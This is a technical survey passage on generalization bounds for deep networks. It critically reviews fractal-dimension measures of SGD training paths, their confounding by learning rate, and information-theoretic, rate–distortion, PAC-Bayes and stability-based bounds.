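For the seven-layer MNIST network, the partial Spearman correlation of the Euclidean dimension fell from 0.81 at batch size 32 to 0.19 at 256. The loss-based dimension's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.30 but stayed statistically significant at every batch size. With five layers, the Euclidean correlation was significant only at batch size 32. So the learning rate explains much, but not all, of the relation on MNIST.

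On the housing data, the loss-based dimension had significant partial correlations with the generalization gap in eight of 12 cases, and seven of those were negative, down to −0.82. In those seven cases, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap at a given batch size after accounting for the learning rate, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because the learning rate explains fewer of its correlations. That seems too favorable, since so many of the remaining correlations contradict the theory.

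A third test compares runs with identical settings using conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the dimension and the gap are independent given the learning rate. Tan and colleagues tested its significance by shuffling the values among runs that differed only in their random seed and recomputing the statistic many times. The dependence was significant in 4 of 24 tests on MNIST and 20 of 24 on housing. However, the statistic doesn't show the direction of the dependence, and the partial correlations suggest that much of it is opposite to what the theory predicts, with larger dimensions accompanying smaller gaps.

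The MNIST result is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The test depends on small differences between seeds, and with only ten seeds for each setting and noisy dimension estimates, it could easily miss a real relation. Tan and colleagues separately ran SGD for 15,000 iterations after convergence and estimated the dimension in three successive windows of 5,000. The values changed little, but for the five-layer MNIST network the Spearman correlation between the first and third windows was only 0.45 for the Euclidean dimension and 0.65 for the loss-based one.

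A 2020 competition on predicting generalization scored entries by the same kind of statistic. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020) describes an entry that compares the fractal dimension of a network's decision boundary with that of the boundary between classes in the training data. With its best settings, it did better than a measure based on the norm of the Jacobian on one task (0.041 against 0.0094) and worse on another (0.020 against 0.031). Alexiev does not consider the method competitive with the best entries.

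### Bad starting points and wider networks

Another way to rule out the learning rate and batch size is to hold them fixed and change the generalization gap by other means, as Tan and colleagues did with adversarial initialization. They trained a network on random labels until it had memorized them, then trained it on the true labels starting from those weights. Such networks fit the true labels but generalize worse than randomly initialized ones.

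If dimension tracks the generalization gap, it should be higher for the badly initialized networks. It was higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. For a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the five-layer network on MNIST, both dimensions were lower even though the gap was larger.

These failures do not contradict the bounds, which also contain a term for the dependence between the path and the training data. Memorizing random labels for the training images may well increase that term. Tan and colleagues conjecture that it can dominate the bound, in which case one can infer little about the gap from the dimension alone.

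They also varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As the width grew, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern called double descent, while the generalization gap changed in only one direction. The Euclidean dimension followed the double descent, the loss-based dimension was erratic, and neither tracked the gap.

In the grid experiments on image data, every network has 100% training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy equals the test error, and a measure that predicts one also predicts the other. Some of the CIFAR-100 networks never reached 100%, so their gap and test error differ. Among the CIFAR-100 networks, the Euclidean dimension correlated with test accuracy, whereas the bounds concern the gap.

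### Sharpness dimension and sample size

Tuci and colleagues tested their sharpness dimension against the older measures. They trained their smallest network, which had three layers and 12,960 weights, on MNIST with five learning rates and five batch sizes. The spanning-tree dimensions did not track the generalization gap. Lifetime sums had only weak positive correlations with it, and the largest expansion rate alone had a weak negative correlation. The sharpness dimension tracked the gap best, and computing it from the exact spectrum worked better than estimating it.

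The estimated sharpness dimension's advantage shrank in a five-layer network with 278,800 weights. It had the highest overall Kendall coefficient, but a spanning-tree dimension computed from the last 5,000 training iterations had a slightly higher granulated average. With 25 networks, the Kendall coefficient of two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so small differences between measures are weak evidence that one predicts generalization better than another.

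Tuci and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using three optimizers. Versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the generalization gap. The spanning-tree dimensions and lifetime sums worked in some settings but not others. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, the classical measure of sharpness, had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW.

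The learning rate may be a shared cause here too, because it appears in the definition of the dimension. A Hessian eigenvalue $\kappa$ contributes the rate $\ln|1-\eta\kappa|$. When every $\eta\kappa$ is small, this rate is about $-\eta\kappa$, so changing $\eta$ rescales all the rates equally and leaves the dimension unchanged. At the edge of stability, some $\eta\kappa$ are close to 2, and changing $\eta$ then changes the dimension even if the Hessian stays the same. This comparison did not include the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which had beaten both dimensions on MNIST in Tan's experiments.

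Tuci and colleagues also followed single networks through grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fit its training data. The networks learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the possible sums. Over 100 checkpoints, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap about as strongly as lifetime sums and standard sharpness measures did, or more strongly. Training time is a confounder here, since any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate with a shrinking gap. In one run the dimension fell sharply as test accuracy jumped, which a steady trend would not explain. But it rose again after test accuracy reached 100%, although no gap remained.

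*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* reports that lifetime sums correlated with the generalization gap for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on MNIST images converted to graphs. The correlation was weaker for larger training sets, especially in the graph network. The paper suggests that training on more data makes it harder to reach a local minimum, and the method samples the training path around such a minimum.

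### The Fourier fractal dimension

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, return to the tail index. They record how the logarithm of each weight changes between epochs and fit a stable distribution to these changes in each layer. The characteristic function $\phi$ of a stable distribution satisfies

$$\ln\big(-\ln|\phi(u)|^2\big)=\ln2+\alpha\ln|\sigma u|.$$

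Plotting the left side against $\ln|\sigma u|$ gives a line with slope $\alpha$. The Fourier dimension is this slope, so it is another estimate of a tail index.

They compared it with 27 other measures on convolutional networks, including a modified AlexNet. These are the Kendall coefficients for the Fourier dimension and its closest competitors:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
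| Fourier dimension | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.551 |
| PAC-Bayes, tolerance to weight noise | 0.613 | 0.545 | 0.546 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from zero weights | 0.369 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| Inverse margin | 0.473 | 0.657 | 0.386 |

On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), one of the PAC-Bayes measures scores slightly higher than Florindo and Misturini's measure, although they write that theirs is the best on all three data sets. Their measure's lead of 0.005 on MNIST is negligible. The spacing of the coefficients in their table suggests about 18 networks for MNIST, or 153 pairs, so reversing a single pair would change the coefficient by 0.013, more than twice the lead. The comparison leaves out other path dimensions and the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so it does not show whether the Fourier dimension adds anything to them.

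### No measure is tight for every data distribution

A measure could rank networks well and still give a poor estimate of the generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that poor estimates are sometimes unavoidable. Their first result is about estimates of the true error rate that use only the training set and the trained classifier. If the set of classifiers has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, every such estimate is off by at least about 1/8 for many combinations of algorithm and data distribution.

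Suppose there are $d$ equally likely inputs, any binary labeling is possible, and a network fits all the labels in a training set that covers half of the inputs. Its error rate over all inputs is 0 if the remaining labels happen to match its predictions, and about 1/4 if they are chosen by fair coin tosses. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error rate based only on them is off by at least 1/8 in one of the cases.

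This result does not cover a path dimension, which also depends on how training reached the final network. The second result of Gastpar and colleagues allows the estimate to depend on the training algorithm too. They show that if an algorithm learns certain sets of functions well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every distribution.

The main example uses parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of bits in some fixed subset of the input are 1. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a network learns a parity $h$ that fits all its training labels, but there are too few examples to rule out another parity $g$. The network's true error rate is 0 if the labels come from $h$ and 1/2 if they come from $g$, so any estimate of it is off by at least 1/4 in at least one case. Knowing the training path does not help, because the training data are the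 same in both cases. With the same random batches, SGD therefore follows the same path, which has the same dimension. With 11 classes, the corresponding functions disagree on 10/11 of inputs, and the unavoidable error in the estimate rises to about 0.45.

The full path bounds can avoid this conclusion because their information term depends on the data distribution, but nobody can compute that term from a single training run. The argument also does not rule out a measure that ranks image classifiers correctly, because the argument concerns accuracy over all distributions, including ones unlike real images. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, and acknowledge that other readings of their results are possible.

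Numerical estimates of path bounds are also loose. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* estimates its stability-based bounds on the largest gap along the path at 48% to 105%, while the measured gaps range from 4.6% to 12.8%. The calculation uses the number of iterations instead of a topological measure. It also estimates stability from 500 held-out examples, which understates the bounds.

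### What would count as causal evidence

Causal evidence requires changing the dimension directly, with the other training settings fixed, and checking whether the generalization gap changes too. Birdal and colleagues' penalty on the dimension does this, but it may have helped mainly by improving convergence. Florindo and Misturini built an optimizer that lowers their Fourier measure and report smoother training and competitive error rates, but these results do not show that the gap shrank. A convincing test would include a second penalty that has the same effect on training loss and step lengths but does not change the dimension.

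A less demanding experiment would train networks with different learning rates and batch sizes, then measure all of them with the same learning rate and batch size. Normally, the extra 5,000 iterations used for measurement keep each network's training settings. If the correlation disappeared, it probably came from how SGD moves during the measurement. If it survived, the learning rate could still affect both dimension and generalization by changing where in weight space training ends, so this test can refute a causal claim more easily than it can confirm one.

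The learning rate might also improve generalization by lowering the dimension. Controlling for the learning rate with partial correlations would then hide a real effect of the dimension. To test this, one could raise the learning rate while using a penalty to keep the dimension constant. If the learning rate helps by lowering the dimension, most of the improvement in generalization should disappear.

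## How both approaches relate to information-theoretic bounds

If the weights did not depend on the training examples, the expected generalization gap would be zero, because those examples would be no different from new ones. Information-theoretic bounds are based on a measure of this dependence. They include the code-length bounds as a special case, and they use the covering argument behind fractal dimension when the weights are rounded before the information in them is measured.

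### Mutual information and the expected gap

Let $S$ be the random training set and $W$ the weights that training produces from it. Drawing a second training set independently and pairing it with $W$ gives a mismatched pair. The mutual information is the KL divergence between the distributions of true and mismatched pairs:

$$I(S;W)=\mathrm{KL}(P_{S,W}\,\|\,P_S\otimes P_W).$$

The mutual information $I(S;W)$ is zero exactly when $W$ is independent of $S$. If $W$ has countably many possible values, $I(S;W)=H(W)-H(W|S)$, where the entropy $H(W)=\mathbb E[\ln(1/P(W))]$ measures the uncertainty about the weights and $H(W|S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $S$ is known.

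Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, assume that the loss of every fixed network is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that $\mathbb E[e^{t(\ell-\mathbb E\ell)}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for all $t$. They then bound the expected gap:

$$\big|\mathbb E[R(W)-\hat R(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2I(S;W)}{m}}.$$

Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with $\sigma=1/2$, which makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2m)}$.

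The proof uses an inequality that holds for any function $F$ and any two distributions $\pi$ and $\rho$. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

$$\mathbb E_\pi[F]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\ln\Big(e^F\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big)\Big]\le\ln\mathbb E_\rho[e^F].$$

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of true pairs, $\rho$ that of mismatched pairs, and $F=tg$, where $g=R(W)-\hat R(W)$ is the gap. In a mismatched pair the network is independent of the data, so $g$ is an average of $m$ independent terms with mean zero, and $\ln\mathbb E_\rho[e^{tg}]\le t^2\sigma^2/(2m)$. For true pairs this gives

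$$t\,\mathbb E[g]-\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2m}\le I(S;W).$$

Setting $t=m\,\mathbb E[g]/\sigma^2$ yields the theorem. (Xu and Raginsky's own proof uses $\hat R(W)$ in place of $g$. This does not quite work, because $R(W)$ varies from network to network however large $m$ is, but subtracting it first repairs the proof.)

The theorem also gives the minimum information required for a given gap. With 50,000 examples, an expected gap of 0.14, like that of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on true labels, requires at least 1,960 nats (about 2,800 bits). A gap of 0.90, as on random labels, requires at least 81,000 nats.

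Mutual information is also the smallest average cost that a PAC-Bayes bound can charge. For any distribution $P$ fixed before the data are seen,

$$\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\|P)\big]=I(S;W)+\mathrm{KL}(P_W\|P).$$

The best choice is therefore $P_W$, the distribution of trained weights averaged over all training sets. Nobody can compute it in practice because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

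A small expected gap allows large gaps in rare runs. Xu and Raginsky's high-probability version of the bound replaces $I(S;W)$ with roughly $I(S;W)/\delta$. With 50,000 examples and $I(S;W)=1{,}000$ nats, the bound on the expected gap is 0.1, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is 0.89. The finite-set bound with $\ln|H|=1{,}000$ is about 0.1 at the same confidence.

### Short codes carry little information

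Suppose a prefix-free code describes $W$ in $b(W)$ bits. Then

$$I(S;W)\le H(W)\le\ln2\cdot\mathbb E[b(W)].$$

The first inequality holds because $H(W|S)$ cannot be negative. The second holds because the average code length, in nats, is at least the entropy plus a KL divergence, which is also nonnegative. Yang and colleagues use the same chain to bound the information in the part of a network that turns inputs into internal representations.

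For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{\ln2\cdot\mathbb E[b(W)]/(2m)}$, which is the code-length bound without its confidence term. With 50,000 examples, an average of 1,440 bits again gives a bound of 0.1. The argument also allows a helper string $s$. Because $s$ is independent of $S$, $I(S;W)\le I(S;W|s)$, and the right side is at most the average description length of $W$ for a decoder that has $s$. Compression cannot add information about the data, so a compressed network $\hat W$ also satisfies $I(S;\hat W)\le I(S;W)$.

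The mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the training data and the weights can be far smaller than the description length of the weights. If an algorithm ignores its data and returns 20 million random 32-bit weights, describing them takes 640 million bits, but $I(S;W)=0$.

The Gibbs algorithm is a less trivial example. It draws weights with probability proportional to $Q(w)e^{-\beta\hat R(w)}$, where $Q$ is fixed in advance and $\hat R(w)$ is the training loss. A larger $\beta$ favors networks with low training loss more strongly. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky cite a bound of $\beta/(2m)$ on the algorithm's expected gap. This bound does not depend on the number of weights. With $\beta=\sqrt m$ and 50,000 examples, it is about 0.002. To reach an expected gap of 0.90 on random labels, the algorithm would need $\beta\ge90{,}000$.

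### Exact weights can carry infinite information

Suppose $W$ is a real number with a continuous distribution, and training is deterministic. Then $H(W|S)=0$ at any finite precision, and each further binary digit of $W$ adds about one bit of information about $S$, so the total grows without limit. This happens even when training only averages $m$ Gaussian numbers, which carries little risk of overfitting. Computers store weights to finite precision, which makes the information finite but possibly very large.

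Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by measuring only how well one can tell the training examples from unused ones, given the trained weights. They draw $2m$ examples, arrange them in $m$ pairs and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the trained weights give about the coin tosses when all the pairs are known.

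Each coin toss carries one bit, so CMI is at most $m\ln2$, even for exact real weights. It is also at most $H(W)$, so short codes still give small bounds. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb E[R(W)-\hat R(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{m}}.$$

The proof applies the same argument as before to the difference in loss between the two members of each pair. This difference lies between $-1$ and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which doubles $\sigma$. The bound is below 1 when CMI is less than $m/2$ nats, or 0.72 bits per training example.

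Sample compression also bounds CMI. If $k$ training examples determine the classifier, CMI is at most $k\ln(2m)$. The upright rectangle from earlier needs four examples, so for $m=50{,}000$ its CMI is at most 46 nats. Its ordinary mutual information is infinite when the data are continuous, because its sides pass through training points. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that the expected error rate is at most twice the expected training error plus $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/m$. The rectangle makes no training errors, so its expected error rate is at most 0.28%.

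### Paying only for approximate weights

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, take a different approach. They replace $W$ with a rougher version $\hat W$ and count only the information in $\hat W$:

$$\big|\mathbb E[R(W)-\hat R(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2I(S;\hat W)}{m}}+\varepsilon.$$

This holds for any $\hat W$ whose expected gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the expected gap of $W$. It follows from applying Xu and Raginsky's theorem to $\hat W$ and adding the difference.

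Unlike Arora and colleagues' theorem, this one covers the original network. But $\varepsilon$ depends on behavior on new data, so it can be large even when the two networks are close on the training set. For example, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 when the accurate $g$ replaces the earlier network $f$, which is right only on its training inputs. $\hat W$ can also be the same fixed network for every training set. It then carries no information about the training set and has an expected gap of zero, so $\varepsilon$ is the same gap the theorem is meant to bound. The theorem is therefore useful only if one can bound $\varepsilon$ without measuring that gap.

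An $L$-Lipschitz loss does this, because moving the weights by $r$ then changes the gap by at most $2Lr$. The information needed is then the rate–distortion function

$$\mathrm{RD}(r)=\inf I(W;\hat W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\|W-\hat W\|\le r,$$

and the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{RD}(r)/m}+2Lr$ for every $r$. Claude Shannon showed what this function means in practice. If someone trains many networks on independent training sets and encodes all their weights together, $\mathrm{RD}(r)$ is the number of nats per network needed to recover the weights to within an average distance $r$.

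Sefidgaran and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the mean of $m$ Gaussian vectors, but they assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the squared distance between weight vectors. Only a loss that doesn't depend on the weights satisfies this, because dividing a move of length $a$ into $k$ equal steps limits the total change to a constant times $k(a/k)^2=a^2/k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The example still gives a useful result under the ordinary Lipschitz condition. Suppose $W$ is the mean of 50,000 samples with variance 1, and let $\hat W$ be the true mean, which carries no information about the samples. The average distance between $W$ and $\hat W$ is 0.0036, so with Lipschitz constant $L=1$ the expected gap is at most 0.007, whereas the ordinary bound is infinite.

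They also prove a high-probability bound that depends on $\delta$ through $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $1/\delta$. But this bound requires $\hat W$ to work under every joint distribution of data and weights whose KL divergence from the true one is at most $\ln(1/\delta)$, which excludes algorithms that are compressible only in typical runs.

### How fractal dimension appears

If $N_r$ balls of radius $r$ cover all possible trained weights, rounding $W$ to the nearest center gives $\mathrm{RD}(r)\le\ln N_r$. Dividing both sides by $\ln(1/r)$ and letting $r$ go to zero turns the right side into the Minkowski dimension. The left side becomes the rate–distortion dimension

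$$\dim_R=\limsup_{r\to0}\frac{\mathrm{RD}(r)}{\ln(1/r)},$$

which is therefore never larger. For large enough $m$, and if this ratio approaches its limit uniformly in $m$, Sefidgaran and colleagues bound the expected gap by $\sqrt{4\sigma^2\dim_R\ln(mL^2)/m}$. For a loss between 0 and 1, this is smaller than the main term of Şimşekli and colleagues' Theorem 1 by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at the same dimension.

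The rate–distortion dimension can be much smaller than the Minkowski dimension because it gives little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose training returns the same weights in 99% of runs and a random point in a 100-dimensional cube in the other 1%. The Minkowski dimension of the possible weights is 100, but the rate–distortion dimension is 1.

This dimension describes how the final weights vary across training sets, not the path of a single run. Like the Minkowski dimension, it is 0 for weights stored to finite precision, so the useful quantity is $\mathrm{RD}(r)$ at a finite $r$.

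The two arguments are closely related, as an example with one learned number shows. Suppose training on 50,000 examples produces a number $W$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $L$-Lipschitz with values between 0 and 1.

1. Divide the interval into 224 cells of length $1/\sqrt m\approx0.0045$, and round $W$ to the center of its cell.
2. The rounded number has at most 224 values, so it carries at most $\ln224\approx5.4$ nats. The information bound on its expected gap is $\sqrt{5.4/100{,}000}\approx0.0074$.
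3. Rounding moves $W$ by at most half a cell, which changes the gap by at most $L/\sqrt m\approx0.0045L$.

For $L=1$, the total is 0.012. The covering argument uses the same cells as balls of radius $1/(2\sqrt m)$ and applies the finite-set bound to their centers. It gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln224+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}+\frac{L}{\sqrt m},$$

which is 0.014 at 95% confidence. Only the confidence term differs.

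With $d$ learned numbers, a grid with the same spacing in each coordinate has about $m^{d/2}$ cells, so the information is at most about $\frac d2\ln m$. Xu and Raginsky derive a bound of this form for rounded weights in a $d$-dimensional subspace. If the weights occupy only a fractal part of the space, fewer cells are needed. For example, 32 intervals of length 0.0041 cover the Cantor set, so a learned number confined to it carries at most $\ln32\approx3.5$ nats at that precision. This is close to the 5.4 nats for the whole interval times the Cantor set's dimension, 0.63, as expected.

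### The dependence of a path on the data

A bound on the largest gap along a path needs more than the information in the final weights. The standard tool is total mutual information,

$$I_\infty(S,\mathcal W_S)=\ln\sup_A\frac{\Pr[(S,\mathcal W_S)\in A]}{\Pr[(S',\mathcal W_S)\in A]},$$

where $S'$ is an independent training set and $A$ is any event with positive probability for the mismatched pair. Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of this kind of ratio, while total mutual information takes its largest value.

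To use it, let $A$ be the event that some network on the path violates the covering bound. If the path were independent of the data, this event would have some small probability $\delta'$. For the real pair, the probability is at most $e^{I_\infty}\delta'$. Requiring this to be $\delta$ gives

$$\ln(1/\delta')=I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta),$$

which is why the information term sits next to $\ln(1/\delta)$ in these bounds.

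Şimşekli and colleagues liken their assumption H5 to mutual information and to stability. If the total mutual information $I_\infty$ is at most $\ln M$, H5 holds with the constant $M$. H5 is the weaker condition because it only has to hold for the events used in their proof. The earlier lower bound on $\ln M$ for true CIFAR-10 labels therefore also applies to $I_\infty$.

Taking the largest ratio can make the total mutual information much larger than the ordinary mutual information. Suppose that training memorizes 50,000 coin-toss labels in one run out of a thousand, chosen at random, and returns a fixed network in the others. The ordinary mutual information is about 35 nats, but the total mutual information is about 34,700 nats.

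*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) uses a less extreme measure, by applying the PAC-Bayes argument to whole paths instead of single networks. Let $P$ be a distribution over paths fixed before the data, and $Q_S$ the distribution of paths that training on $S$ produces. In the form that Leroux and colleagues give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest gap on a path $\mathcal W$ drawn from $Q_S$ is at most

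$$2Lr+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_r(\mathcal W)}{m}}+\frac{\ln\frac{dQ_S}{dP}(\mathcal W)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{C\lambda B^2}{m},$$

where $C$ is a constant and one chooses $\lambda$ in advance. The new term is the logarithm of how much more likely the path is under $Q_S$ than under $P$. If $P$ is the distribution of paths averaged over training sets, this logarithm averages to $I(S;\mathcal W_S)$ and does not exceed $I_\infty$. It is small only if $P$ resembles the paths of real training runs. Leroux and colleagues write that one can calculate such terms for gradient descent with continuous Gaussian noise, but that no usable bound is known for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

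For the weights at a single time, Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, obtain an explicit expression by following the divergence as it changes during training. They compare the algorithm with a process that never sees the data. At time $t$, the difference between the two processes' steps adds some amount $\Delta(t)$ to the divergence, while the data-free process's tendency to forget its past reduces the divergence at a rate $\gamma$. The information term after time $T$ is then roughly

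$$\int_0^Te^{-\gamma(T-t)}\Delta(t)\,dt.$$

If $\Delta$ is constant, this never exceeds $\Delta/\gamma$, however long training lasts. The proof treats the steps as occurring at random times, one per unit of time on average, so that calculus can be applied to an algorithm with discrete steps. This covers SGD without assuming small steps or Gaussian noise, but the bound applies to an average over different numbers of steps. It also requires a data-free process whose dependence on its past fades quickly and whose steps are still similar to those of the real algorithm.

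### Replacing information with stability

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* removes the information term. Its stability condition compares two training runs that use the same random choices but whose training sets differ in $J$ examples. For a weight vector selected from one run's path, the other run's path must contain a weight vector whose loss on any example differs from the first vector's loss by at most $J\beta$, on average over the random choices.

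The proof splits the training set into blocks of $J$ examples. Replacing one block with fresh examples changes the losses on the path by at most $J\beta$, and the new path is independent of the old block. The old block can therefore serve as test data. For a path with $T$ weight vectors and a loss between 0 and 1, this bounds the expected largest gap by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{J}}+2J\beta.$$

Larger blocks provide more test data but require replacing more examples. With the best $J$, the bound is proportional to $\beta^{1/3}$, up to the logarithm. If $\beta$ is $1/m$, the bound shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. For 50,000 examples, 5,000 iterates and $\beta=1/m$, blocks of 2,000 give a bound of 0.26, compared with 0.037 for a data-independent list of the same length. The paper calls the slower rate a deliberate trade-off. The other limitations it lists are that the bounds hold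 only on average and use Euclidean distance.

One can replace the number of iterates with a fractal dimension, a lifetime sum or positive magnitude. At one extreme, taking $J=1$ and a single weight vector gives the classical stability bound of $2\beta$. At the other, a set chosen in advance has $\beta=0$, so one can set $J=m$ and recover the usual bound for such a set.

Proving that $\beta$ is small is harder. The paper adds up the instability of every iterate, which for smooth convex losses gives a $\beta$ of order $T^2/m$. For 5,000 iterates and 50,000 examples, $T^2/m$ is 500 before including constants and step sizes, so the guarantee is vacuous unless those factors are very small. A result for non-convex losses requires step sizes that shrink like $1/k$ after $k$ steps.

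### Counterexamples from convex optimization

Information-theoretic bounds can fail even when learning is easy. In stochastic convex optimization, the loss is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, which stay in a ball of radius $R$. With suitable settings, gradient descent has an expected loss within order $LR/\sqrt m$ of the best possible, regardless of the number of weights.

In one example, the loss is $-w\cdot z$, with $L=R=1$, and the training set has 10,000 examples $z$, each with 100 million coordinates chosen at random from $\pm0.0001$. Minimizing the training loss makes $w$ point in the direction of the examples' mean. The product $w\cdot z$ is then about 0.01 for every training example, but for new examples it is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Anyone who knows $w$ can therefore identify the training examples with near certainty, so CMI is close to its maximum.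 The version of the bound for this setting, $LR\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{CMI}/m}$, gives 2.35, while the actual gap is 0.01.

A learner could avoid revealing its data here by always returning $w=0$, because no other output does better on these data. Attias and coauthors proved in 2024 that this does not work in general. For every learner that is accurate on all distributions, there is a distribution on which CMI grows in proportion to the smallest number of examples sufficient for that accuracy, so the CMI bound does not shrink as data are added. The construction uses on the order of $m^4\ln m$ coordinates. Livni found a similar failure in 2023 for mutual information bounds that treat one example at a time. Haghifam and coauthors showed in the same year that PAC-Bayes, mutual information and CMI bounds can all stay above a constant for gradient descent, even after adding Gaussian noise to the weights.

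The weights in these examples identify the training data through many tiny effects that hardly change the loss, much as $w_2$ did in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Recent responses to these examples discard or blur these effects before measuring information.

*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) projects the weights onto a few random directions, chosen independently of the data, and adds noise. The bound combines the CMI of the resulting weights with the change in the expected gap caused by the projection and noise, as in the rate–distortion bound. The random directions act as a helper string, and the method closely resembles Arora and colleagues' compression of a linear classifier. For the loss $-L\,w\cdot z$, one direction is enough to bound the expected gap by $8LR/\sqrt m$ for every algorithm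 and data distribution. In the example above, the bound is 0.08 instead of 2.35.

This repairs the CMI framework but adds little to what is known about the problem itself. The gap is the inner product of $Lw$ with the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, whose average length is at most $1/\sqrt m$. The expected gap is therefore at most $LR/\sqrt m$, a bound that is eight times smaller and requires no information theory. The paper's extension to a family of non-convex losses is less obvious, but its bound shrinks only as $m^{-1/4}$.

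Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi also conclude that good generalization does not require memorization. Their projected model has nearly the same expected generalization gap as the original, and nobody can reliably identify a large share of its training examples. However, the gaps are close only on average over the random directions. The projected weights can also leave the ball of radius $R$, so Attias and coauthors' theorem does not apply to them.

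Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, shift the weights instead of projecting them. The shift can depend on the whole training run, including the data. They then add Gaussian noise, bound the information that remains about the training data, and add a penalty for how the shift and the noise change the generalization gap. Shifts along flat directions, where the loss hardly curves, add little to this penalty, so the bound is smaller when the final weights vary between runs mainly along those directions.

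For gradient descent on the convex problems, the proof replaces the final weights with their average over all possible values of one training example. The averaged weights contain no information about that example, and the penalty for using them depends on how far the final weights move when the example changes. The resulting bound recovers the $LR/\sqrt m$ rate, essentially through a stability argument.

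Peng and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training six networks for each setting, and obtained bounds only a few percentage points above the measured gap in loss. The information terms almost vanish in these bounds, as they acknowledge, and the penalty makes up most of the total. In the tests of learning rate and batch size, they chose a setting that moves the weights almost all the way to their average over training runs. That average does not depend on the particular training set, so its expected gap is zero and the penalty is close to the gap of the original network. Estimating the penalty requires gradients on held-out data, so the close match is weak evidence that information explains the gap.

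### Assumptions compared

All the bounds below assume independent training examples.

| Bound | What it covers | What it charges for | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | The compressed network | Number and precision of its parameters | Scores nearly match on the training set; code and helper string fixed before the data |
| Code length | The decoded network | Bits in its codeword | Prefix-free code fixed before the data |
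| Hausdorff dimension | Every network on the path | Dimension of the path and $\ln M$ | Bounded, Lipschitz loss; bounded and regular path; H5; large $m$ |
| Mutual information | The trained network, on average | $I(S;W)$ | Sub-Gaussian loss; finite information |
| Conditional mutual information | The trained network, on average | Information about which examples were used | Bounded loss |
| Rate–distortion | The trained network, on average | Information in approximate weights | Sub-Gaussian loss; approximation preserves the gap, for example through a Lipschitz loss |
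| PAC-Bayes on random sets | Every network on the path | Covering number and the path's likelihood ratio | Bounded, Lipschitz loss; distribution over paths fixed before the data |
| Set stability | The largest gap on the path, on average | Size or dimension of the path, and $\beta$ | Bounded loss, Lipschitz on the path; path changes little when examples change |
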